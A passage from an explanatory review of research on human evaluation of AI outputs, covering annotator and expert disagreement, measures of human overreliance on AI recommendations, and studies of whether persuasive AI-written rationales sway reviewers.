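| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because its categories describe the replies, and the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from them. Two replies nearly always differ in length, perhaps even when everyone agreed, so a difference in length may not explain a disagreement. Careless clicks can't be detected from the text at all. The researchers also agreed only moderately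 on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The study does show that most diverging pairs contain something that sensible people could disagree about.

### Answers with no view behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in PRISM, a dataset of AI replies that people scored on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where someone had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

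In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these scores had no preference behind them and that 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot. They based this on the content, reasoning that nobody has deep convictions about a greeting. The split is only as reliable as that reasoning, and it applies only to inconsistent scores.

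Their second collection, PluriHarms, has ratings from 100 people of how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of prompts that, in the judgment of one of the researchers, ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised an indirect measure for the rest of the data:

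$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

The themes are kinds of harm, such as self-harm or loss of privacy. Three language models assigned themes to the prompts, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. They also included only people who had rated at least five prompts in a theme. A ratio far below 1 means that a person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

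They split the annotators at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five that judged each prompt by majority vote, and report that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 reversals when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half votes, but they don't explain how they calculated the percentage. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, as its creators report, 17 reversals would be 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the reversals from removing each half.

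A bigger problem is that the filter can remove reviewers who distinguish mild requests from severe ones and keep reviewers who don't. Suppose a woman rates five prompts about weapons at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, according to how much each would help an attacker. She rates five prompts about privacy at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the same principle. Her ratio is about 1 in both themes, so she appears to have no real preferences. A colleague who gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30 has a ratio of 0. The filter would keep him and remove her. His average is also higher (60 against her 50), so the filter's choice of reviewers could explain part of the 13-point gap.

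Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces a better model. But their underlying objection applies to both sides of the debate. If an annotator has no view, averaging her answer with others adds noise, and preserving it as a minority opinion doesn't help either. The repeated scores in PRISM support this objection better than the filter does.

### What pooling conceals

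Most preference tests make reviewers choose between replies, so they can't show that a reviewer would have been happy with either one. Chua and colleagues avoided this by asking 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI replies as acceptable or not. Three participants judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies each had majority support. A system that learns only from the top reply ignores the other acceptable ones. The reply in position C came top on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

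Chua and colleagues see the discarded replies as signs of coexisting cultural and practical viewpoints. The 79% figure alone is not enough evidence of this. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they can show that someone judged a reply from a particular viewpoint.

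Picking the top reply for each prompt can also mislead. Reply A came top on 57 prompts and reply B on 36, although B had more acceptances overall (220 against 212). Ties are common because each reply gets only three votes. If reviewers accepted replies at random 65% of the time and ties went to the earlier letter, A would come top on about 56 prompts and B on about 31. Much of A's lead may therefore come from breaking ties alphabetically.

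Pooling also affects what a system learns. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict which of two replies people prefer, the models favored one reply about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's label. Models that predicted a range of scores for each reply were better at identifying the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

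### How far experts agree

Physicians disagree too, which suggests that disagreement is not mainly a problem with crowd workers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing AI systems, physicians judged whether AI replies met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers put agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%, presumably because they calculated it differently. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

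Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians therefore don't explain the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases. But their model has no separate term for the case, so this remainder also includes real differences in quality between replies, on which physicians may well agree.

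The most useful result is that physicians disagreed more often when the question was unclear. A separate group process had labelled some conversations as missing context or ambiguously phrased, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in these as in conversations with no uncertainty. Where the medicine was uncertain, the odds barely changed (1.01 times). Physicians can apparently agree that a question is open, but they fill in missing facts differently. Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and without repeated judgments nobody can tell how much of it comes from slips.

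*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, had experts compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison was a choice between two pieces with no ties, chance agreement would be about 50% and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.42, close to the figure for HealthBench. Comparisons took over an hour on average, so haste seems an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Two competent accountants may well weigh the many qualities of a finished piece of work differently.

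Expertise matters when reviewers have to recognise something specific. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to people in distress. Two raters from a professional counselling program looked for three behaviors: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's own account of events or of who is to blame). Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Agreement among 94 lay participants, measured by ICC, was 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08. Kappa and ICC are different statistics, but kappa with quadratic weights is usually close to this form of ICC, so the gap between the two groups is probably real.

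By majority vote, the lay participants noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). They also rated friend-like and therapist-like replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-like replies contained more endorsements. Expertise doesn't fully explain the difference, since the lay participants used an adapted rubric and even the trained raters did worst on endorsement. It is hard to tell whether a sympathetic reply also takes sides, and a clearer definition of endorsement might help both groups.

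### What a different rubric can change

Reviewers almost never disagree when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, expert raters agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The criteria covered such things as a computed value, a required field or a formatting rule. This makes the grading reliable, but a report can pass every check and still be useless to the client. A checklist like this probably leaves out some of what the GDPval experts disagreed about.

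Judging smaller units of text doesn't improve agreement on everything. In *CQA-EVAL* by Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by AI. Three physicians judged each answer as a whole and rated up to six of its sentences. The table gives Randolph's kappa, a measure of agreement that assumes every category is equally likely by chance. The two figures for sentences come from different ways of combining the ratings.

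| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can use medical knowledge to check whether a single sentence is correct, but its relevance often depends on the sentences around it. Risks are hard to judge whether physicians rate single sentences or whole answers, because they have to notice what the answer leaves out. A checklist of the risks that a good answer should mention might work better than rating each sentence, and Bologna and colleagues suggest trying one.

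The gain in agreement on correctness is hard to interpret, because physicians rating sentence by sentence marked almost everything correct, and Randolph's kappa, like AC1, stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. The change of format also changed the verdicts, raising the average correctness score for answers written by doctors from 0.78 to 0.99.

Forcing a choice can also create disagreement. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank replies that both made sense, so the researchers switched to asking whether each reply was reasonable. Annotators still often disagreed across the full study, which also asked about content and style. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

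### What to publish instead of a majority label

The minimum to publish is every reviewer's verdict on every item, with a code in place of each reviewer's name. Readers can then calculate the majority label, any agreement coefficient and the effect of removing particular reviewers, whereas they can't recover individual verdicts from a majority label. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref only because the datasets' creators helped them release individual annotations that earlier versions had merged.

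The verdicts are hard to interpret without the exact question, the rubric and the information reviewers had about each case. Researchers should also report each reviewer's kind of expertise and whether reviewers could answer "both acceptable" or "no view". A short written reason is worth collecting, at least for items that split the panel. A developer can learn far more about the dose recommendation from "last week's test was normal" than from a vote of seven to three. If training requires a single label, the publisher can still supply one, along with the rule for combining verdicts and breaking ties.

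In a small expert panel, a specialty and a few years of experience may be enough to identify someone. Publishing only broad categories of expertise reduces that risk.

Most datasets lack repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

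## What counts as overreliance and how it is measured

Researchers can measure how often a reviewer agrees with the AI, just as they can measure agreement between two reviewers. Data on agreement with the AI are easy to collect, because workplace software usually logs which recommendations people accept, but they are weak evidence of reliance. A pharmacist who accepts 90% of recommendations may be approving them without checking, or she may have reached the same conclusions herself.

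### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so either can occur without the other. People sometimes follow a source they distrust. They may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

Trust questionnaires are only a rough guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Low trust can be a sign of a careful reviewer. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower trust scores, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

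Researchers need a reference answer to measure overreliance, but not to measure agreement or reliance.

### Answering before and after the advice

To find out what a reviewer would have decided without the AI, researchers can ask. The reviewer studies the case and answers, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. This sequence comes from older research on human advisers, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. If the question has two possible answers, these are the outcomes:

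| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sound | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Sound | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Unsound | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Unsound | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Sound | Either | Not counted |
| Wrong | Unsound | Either | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If a pharmacist decides to halve a dose, sees the AI recommend the same and keeps her answer, her behavior doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she drops an answer that the AI has confirmed, she has followed neither the AI nor her own first judgment. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude matching cases for the same reason.

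Excluding the matching cases leaves out every error that the reviewer and the AI share. Matching advice may also affect the reviewer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues recover some information from these cases by asking reviewers how confident they are before and after the advice. If a reviewer's confidence rises, the advice probably had some effect, even though her answer stayed the same.

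Asking people for a first answer can change how they rely on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others had to make their own prediction first. Those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at recognising which cases it predicted better than they did. A study that asks for first answers may therefore find people following the AI at a rate closer to the ideal than they would in a workplace where the recommendation appears at once.

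An AI can also influence people's first answers. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. They noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next patient. Comparing first and final answers does not detect this influence.

A researcher can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI, as Skitka did with her flight simulator. Suppose the AI gives unsound advice on 100 cases, and reviewers reach the same wrong answer on 20 of them without the AI and on 50 with it. The advice has caused 30 extra errors, and nobody had to commit to an answer before seeing it. But 30 is a net figure. The AI may have misled reviewers on 30 of the 80 cases they would have got right, or misled them on 35 and led them to reconsider and correct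 5 they would have got wrong. This comparison is better for estimating the overall effect of introducing an AI, while recording each reviewer's answer before and after the advice is better for studying how individuals respond to it.

### Agreement without influence

Campagner and colleagues applied several measures to four medical studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. In one, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee MRI scans, and 71% of their final answers matched the AI's. In another, 7 orthopedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, and 72% of their final answers matched the AI's. Judged only by agreement, the two AIs seem to have had about the same effect.

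The first answers give a different picture. The radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, and only 3% of all their answers moved into agreement with the AI. For the orthopedists, the figures were 24% and 19%. Campagner and colleagues summarise the difference with an *influence index*:

$$\text{influence index} = \alpha(\text{final answers, AI}) - \alpha(\text{first answers, AI})$$

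Here α is a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha. The index was 0.00 for the MRI study and 0.27 for the X-ray study.

The high agreement in the MRI study is unsurprising, because the radiologists' first answers were 79% accurate and the AI's were 80% accurate. If their errors were unrelated and each question had two possible answers, they would agree on about 67% of cases (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20) without the radiologists seeing the AI's answers.

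The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Campagner and colleagues also split the MRI results by expertise, confidence, skill and type of support, and the index was positive in every subgroup, from 0.03 to 0.18. These values are hard to reconcile with an overall value of zero, although the influence was clearly small. The X-ray result is based on at most 84 pairs of answers.

The index rises when reviewers move toward the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right, so the influence it measures isn't the same as overreliance either. In the X-ray study, the odds of a wrong answer halved after the advice, so most of the influence seems to have been useful.

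### Weight of advice and the two reliance ratios

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a reviewer moves. The *weight of advice* (WoA) is

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a pharmacist proposes 40 mg, the AI recommends 60 mg and she settles on 45 mg, she has moved 5 mg of the 20 mg between her first answer and the advice, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined if her first answer already matches the advice.

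Campagner and colleagues give a version that uses absolute differences. Its drawback is that a pharmacist who reacts to the advice by moving away from it, to 35 mg, also gets 0.25. With signed differences she gets −0.25, which shows that she moved away from the advice.

If the only choices are yes and no, each weight is 0 or 1, and the average is simply the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switched. Whatever the type of answer, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was sound. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the reviewer was wrong and the AI was right:

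$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after sound advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met sound advice}}$$

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the reviewer was right and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after unsound advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met unsound advice}}$$

Suppose a reviewer's first answer differs from the AI's advice in 100 cases. In 60 of them, she is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 45 of these, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 0.75 and her rate of underreliance is 0.25. In the other 40 cases, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 16 of these, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 0.40 and her rate of overreliance is 0.60.

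Neither ratio is meaningful alone. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.70 and an RSR of about 0.30, and random switching at any other rate also gives ratios that add up to about 1. The reviewer's ratios add up to 1.15. The extra 0.15 is the difference between the 75% of sound advice she follows and the 60% of unsound advice she follows, so she is only slightly better than someone who switches at random.

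Reading the ratios this way changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They gave 200 people 16 hotel reviews each and asked whether each was genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
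|---|---|---|
| RAIR: switched after sound advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR: held firm after unsound advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched after unsound advice | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Trust score, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People in the group without highlights switched their answers almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from this group's RSR of 71.9% that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but people kept their own answers when the advice was wrong because they rejected nearly all advice.

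The highlights may have helped. The gap between the two switching rates was about 7 percentage points wider with them, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the two ratios vary independently, so it could easily be due to chance. Trust scores were nearly identical in the two groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have suggested any effect.

Combining correct acceptances and correct rejections into one score makes overreliance harder to see. If most of the advice is correct, the score rises whenever people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the study did not detect a difference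 between the effects of explanations on acceptance of correct and incorrect advice.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well a reviewer can tell sound recommendations from unsound ones and how readily they accept recommendations in general. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts any that seem sounder than a certain threshold. It also assumes that sound recommendations seem sounder on average than unsound ones, but that the two groups overlap.

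The method needs only the acceptance rate for sound recommendations, *H*, and the acceptance rate for unsound ones, *F*. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is 1.04. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The first quantity, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that sound and unsound recommendations make on the reviewer, and it is 0 if the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The second, *c*, gives the position of the acceptance threshold. It is 0 if the threshold is midway between the two averages and negative if the threshold is lower, which means the reviewer accepts more readily.

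Suppose a pharmacist on the hospital panel, where 80 of 100 recommendations are sound, becomes more willing to accept them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, acceptance of sound items | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| *F*, acceptance of unsound items | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| *d′* | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| *c* | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

Her overreliance has risen from 30% to 50% because her threshold for accepting recommendations has fallen. She is still as good at telling sound recommendations from unsound ones as she was before. She also makes more correct decisions. The panel contains four times as many sound recommendations as unsound ones, so the extra sound ones she accepts outnumber the extra unsound ones.

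If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the best threshold for someone with her discrimination would be lower still, at about −1.32. At that threshold, she would accept 97% of the sound recommendations and 79% of the unsound ones, and would be right about 82 times in 100. If accepting an unsound recommendation did four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, her original threshold of 0 would be best. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't show by itself that a reviewer's threshold is wrong, because the best threshold depends on how common unsound recommendations are and how much harm each kind of error does.

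A change that lowers the threshold raises RAIR and lowers RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that included similar examples. People who saw them had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations only pointed to influential features, and a lower RSR than people who had no explanation, although the confidence intervals were wide. Such explanations may make people more willing to agree with the AI without helping them recognise its errors.

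Signal detection doesn't require reviewers' first answers, so it is useful for auditing real workplaces. But *d′* reflects everything the reviewer knows, not just her response to the AI. An expert who decides every case before looking at the recommendation could have a high *d′*.

If a reviewer accepts everything, *H* and *F* are both 1 and *z* is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. The estimate of *F* is also imprecise when few items are unsound. For example, if the pharmacist accepts 6 of 20 unsound items, the 95% confidence interval for *F* runs from about 0.15 to 0.52.

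### A reviewer who cannot check the AI

All these measures need a reference answer, but having one isn't enough to judge whether a reviewer has behaved badly. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer can't check its recommendations. Accepting everything gives 90 correct decisions out of 100 but lets all 10 errors through. If the reviewer rejects 10 recommendations at random to look vigilant, he will on average reject 9 correct ones and 1 wrong one, leaving only 82 correct decisions. Always accepting is therefore the most accurate policy he has.

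Schemmer and colleagues recount an argument by the automation researchers Wang and colleagues that people who are right 50% of the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues say this holds only if the machine's errors are random, with no pattern that a person could learn to recognise. If an AI's errors are systematic, such as a tendency to misjudge patients on dialysis, a reviewer who knows the pattern can do better than by always accepting its recommendations.

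Whether someone can check a recommendation also depends on what comes with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that decides whether a maze has a way through. If it answers only "yes", a person who doesn't want to solve the maze has to trust the answer blindly or ignore it. If the AI also draws the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, so the check is better for confirming a correct "yes" than for finding the right answer when the AI is wrong.

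The reviewer who can't check the AI overrelies 10 times in 100 if overreliance means accepting an unsound recommendation, but never if it also requires that he could have known better. Schemmer and colleagues' RSR comes closer to this stricter meaning because it includes only cases where the reviewer's first answer was right. But a right answer can be a guess. In the group without highlights, people's first answers about the hotel reviews were 55.5% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. If each person either knew the answer or flipped a coin, they knew it only about 11% of the time, and about four-fifths of their right answers were luck. Under RSR, a person who abandons a lucky guess for bad advice still counts as overreliant, although they had no good reason to keep the guess.

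### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld name two ways to judge each acceptance of a recommendation. *Outcome-graded* reliance is judged by whether the recommendation turned out to be sound, and *strategy-graded* reliance by whether accepting it was the best choice given what the reviewer could know at the time.

Some definitions of appropriate reliance mix the AI's accuracy with its accuracy relative to humans. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". These conditions can conflict. If the AI is right on 60% of a set of difficult scans and radiologists are right on 50%, the AI is more accurate than the radiologists but still often wrong.

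Guo and colleagues give the strategy-based approach a precise form. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{first answer} \neq \text{AI's answer})$$

The benchmark for a person's reliance level is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. A person overrelies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower.

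Because two people can follow the AI equally often but on different cases, Guo and colleagues also compare scores:

- *R∅* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- *Rᵐ* is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- *B* is the real person's score.

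These give two kinds of loss, both as a share of the most that the person and the AI together could gain over the better of the two alone:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

The reviewer with the 100 disagreements followed the AI 69 times, in 45 cases where it was right and 24 where it was wrong, so her reliance level is 0.69. If the records contain enough information to settle every case, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in exactly the 60 cases where it is right and score 100. The reviewer therefore overrelies slightly, at 0.69 against an ideal of 0.60. Someone who had to follow the AI 69 times could still score 91 by accepting all 60 sound recommendations and only 9 unsound ones. The reviewer scored 61, one more than she would have got by always following the AI. Her reliance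 loss is (100 − 91)/40, or 0.225, and her discrimination loss is (91 − 61)/40, or 0.75, where 40 is the difference between the ideal score and the score from always following the AI. Most of her loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations rather than too many.

If the records contained nothing that would help anyone choose between the two answers, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. The ideal level of reliance would then be 1, so the same reviewer would be underrelying, and her one extra correct answer would be luck. Her overreliance rate by Schemmer and colleagues' measure would still be 0.60. The two losses can't be calculated in this case because the ideal decision-maker would do no better than always following the AI, so both formulas would divide by zero.

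Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bansal and co-authors in which people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and co-authors suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved little, and they needed help recognising when it was likely to be wrong.

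In an earlier study of fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker could barely do better than always following the AI. The participants' failure to beat the AI is therefore weak evidence about their judgment.

The weak point of this approach is the ideal decision-maker, because researchers have to estimate what it could have known. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues assume that the experimental data fully represent the truth. When nearly every case is unique, this in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance, which exaggerates discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions. Campagner and colleagues also object that the definition leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level does leave this out, because it only records how often people follow the AI,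 but discrimination loss covers it.

An outcome-based rate is better for counting the errors that get past a reviewer. It does not require estimating what the reviewer could have known, and an unsound prescription harms the patient even if approving it was reasonable. The rational benchmark is better for judging the reviewer and deciding what to change. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, the outcome-based rate is 100% because the reviewer catches none of its errors. The benchmark shows that telling him to be more skeptical would only reduce accuracy, so the hospital would have to give him a way to check the recommendations or stop counting his approval as a safeguard.

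## Do reviewers accept persuasive recommendations with weak support?

To catch an AI's errors, hospital pharmacists need some way to check its recommendations. Many systems give them an argument instead, because a language model can write one for almost any answer. Researchers can test the effect of these arguments by showing people the same recommendations with and without them. If the arguments help, reviewers should accept more sound recommendations and fewer unsound ones, but if they only persuade, reviewers will accept more of both.

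### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 health technology proposals from a competition for social entrepreneurs run by MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total on whether a proposal should go on to the next round. The researchers counted 72 screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were students or recent graduates. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the design in detail.

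GPT-4 judged each proposal in advance on five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether there was a prototype, whether the proposal addressed the competition's question and whether it relied on technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's screeners regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete and understandable and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

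Each screener worked under two of three conditions. They had no recommendation, a bare pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a rationale of about 200 words. In every condition they could read the full application, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. (They could also open an AI-written summary of it, so even the first condition was not quite free of AI.)

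The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as GPT-4. In the "No AI" column, they had not seen GPT-4's decision, so any agreement was independent.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |
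| All 48 proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that, on average, the recommendation had a large effect and the rationale almost none. But when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, the rationale raised agreement by a further 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006), and the increase was the same size when Lane and colleagues allowed for each screener's general strictness. The rationale made no detectable difference for the other recommendations.

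A likely reason is that screeners can see from the bare recommendation which criterion the proposal failed, and can check the application for whether a prototype exists. They can't look up whether a proposal is good enough, so a written case against it can influence them more. But screeners already followed about 80% of the factual rejections when no rationale was given, which left less room for an increase. The finding also depends on only 17 proposals.

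In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues attribute the agreement to rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria, and suggest that screeners took a coherent story as a sign of a good decision. But GPT-4 wrote all five assessments from the same application, so one misreading could affect them all. Consistency would be good evidence if five people had assessed the application separately.

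Whether screeners followed *unsound* recommendations is harder to establish, because the reference answer is the opinion of an independent expert panel and there is no later record of which projects succeeded. iStart's press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a substantial rise in the number of proposals that screeners with rationales rejected but the panel would have advanced. That matters for a competition looking for unusual ideas. But screeners also passed fewer proposals overall when they had rationales: 57%, compared with 62% with bare recommendations and 68% without AI. Anyone who rejects more proposals will reject more good ones, even if their judgment hasn't changed, so the rise doesn't show that the rationales made screeners worse at telling good proposals from bad ones.

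GPT-4's strictness was also partly the researchers' choice. They counted a proposal as failing a criterion if the model estimated its probability of passing at below 75%. They call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries.

A better test is whether the proposals that screeners passed were better than those they failed. Judges from MIT Solve scored all the proposals separately, and the earlier version of the paper has a regression from which the gap in scores can be calculated:

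| Judges' score for | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI advice helped screeners pick better proposals, which means much of their deference was useful. Adding a rationale made screeners more compliant but had no detectable effect on how well they chose. It changed the gap by less than 0.07 on every score, which is within the margin of error. In the earlier version of their paper, Lane and colleagues concluded that bare recommendations led to better choices than recommendations with rationales. In the 2025 version, they claim only that the rationales brought no improvement, which the figures support better.

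### Exam answers that reviewers could not check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted reviewers who could follow an explanation but couldn't verify the answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

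The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw an explanation, written afterwards by another model, arguing that the answer was correct. The third saw R1's full working (its *reasoning trace*), and the fourth saw a summary of it, which is closer to what large AI companies show their users. The last saw arguments both for and against the answer.

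The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The other two are discrimination (*d′*) and the acceptance threshold (*c*), which is lower for people who accept recommendations more readily.

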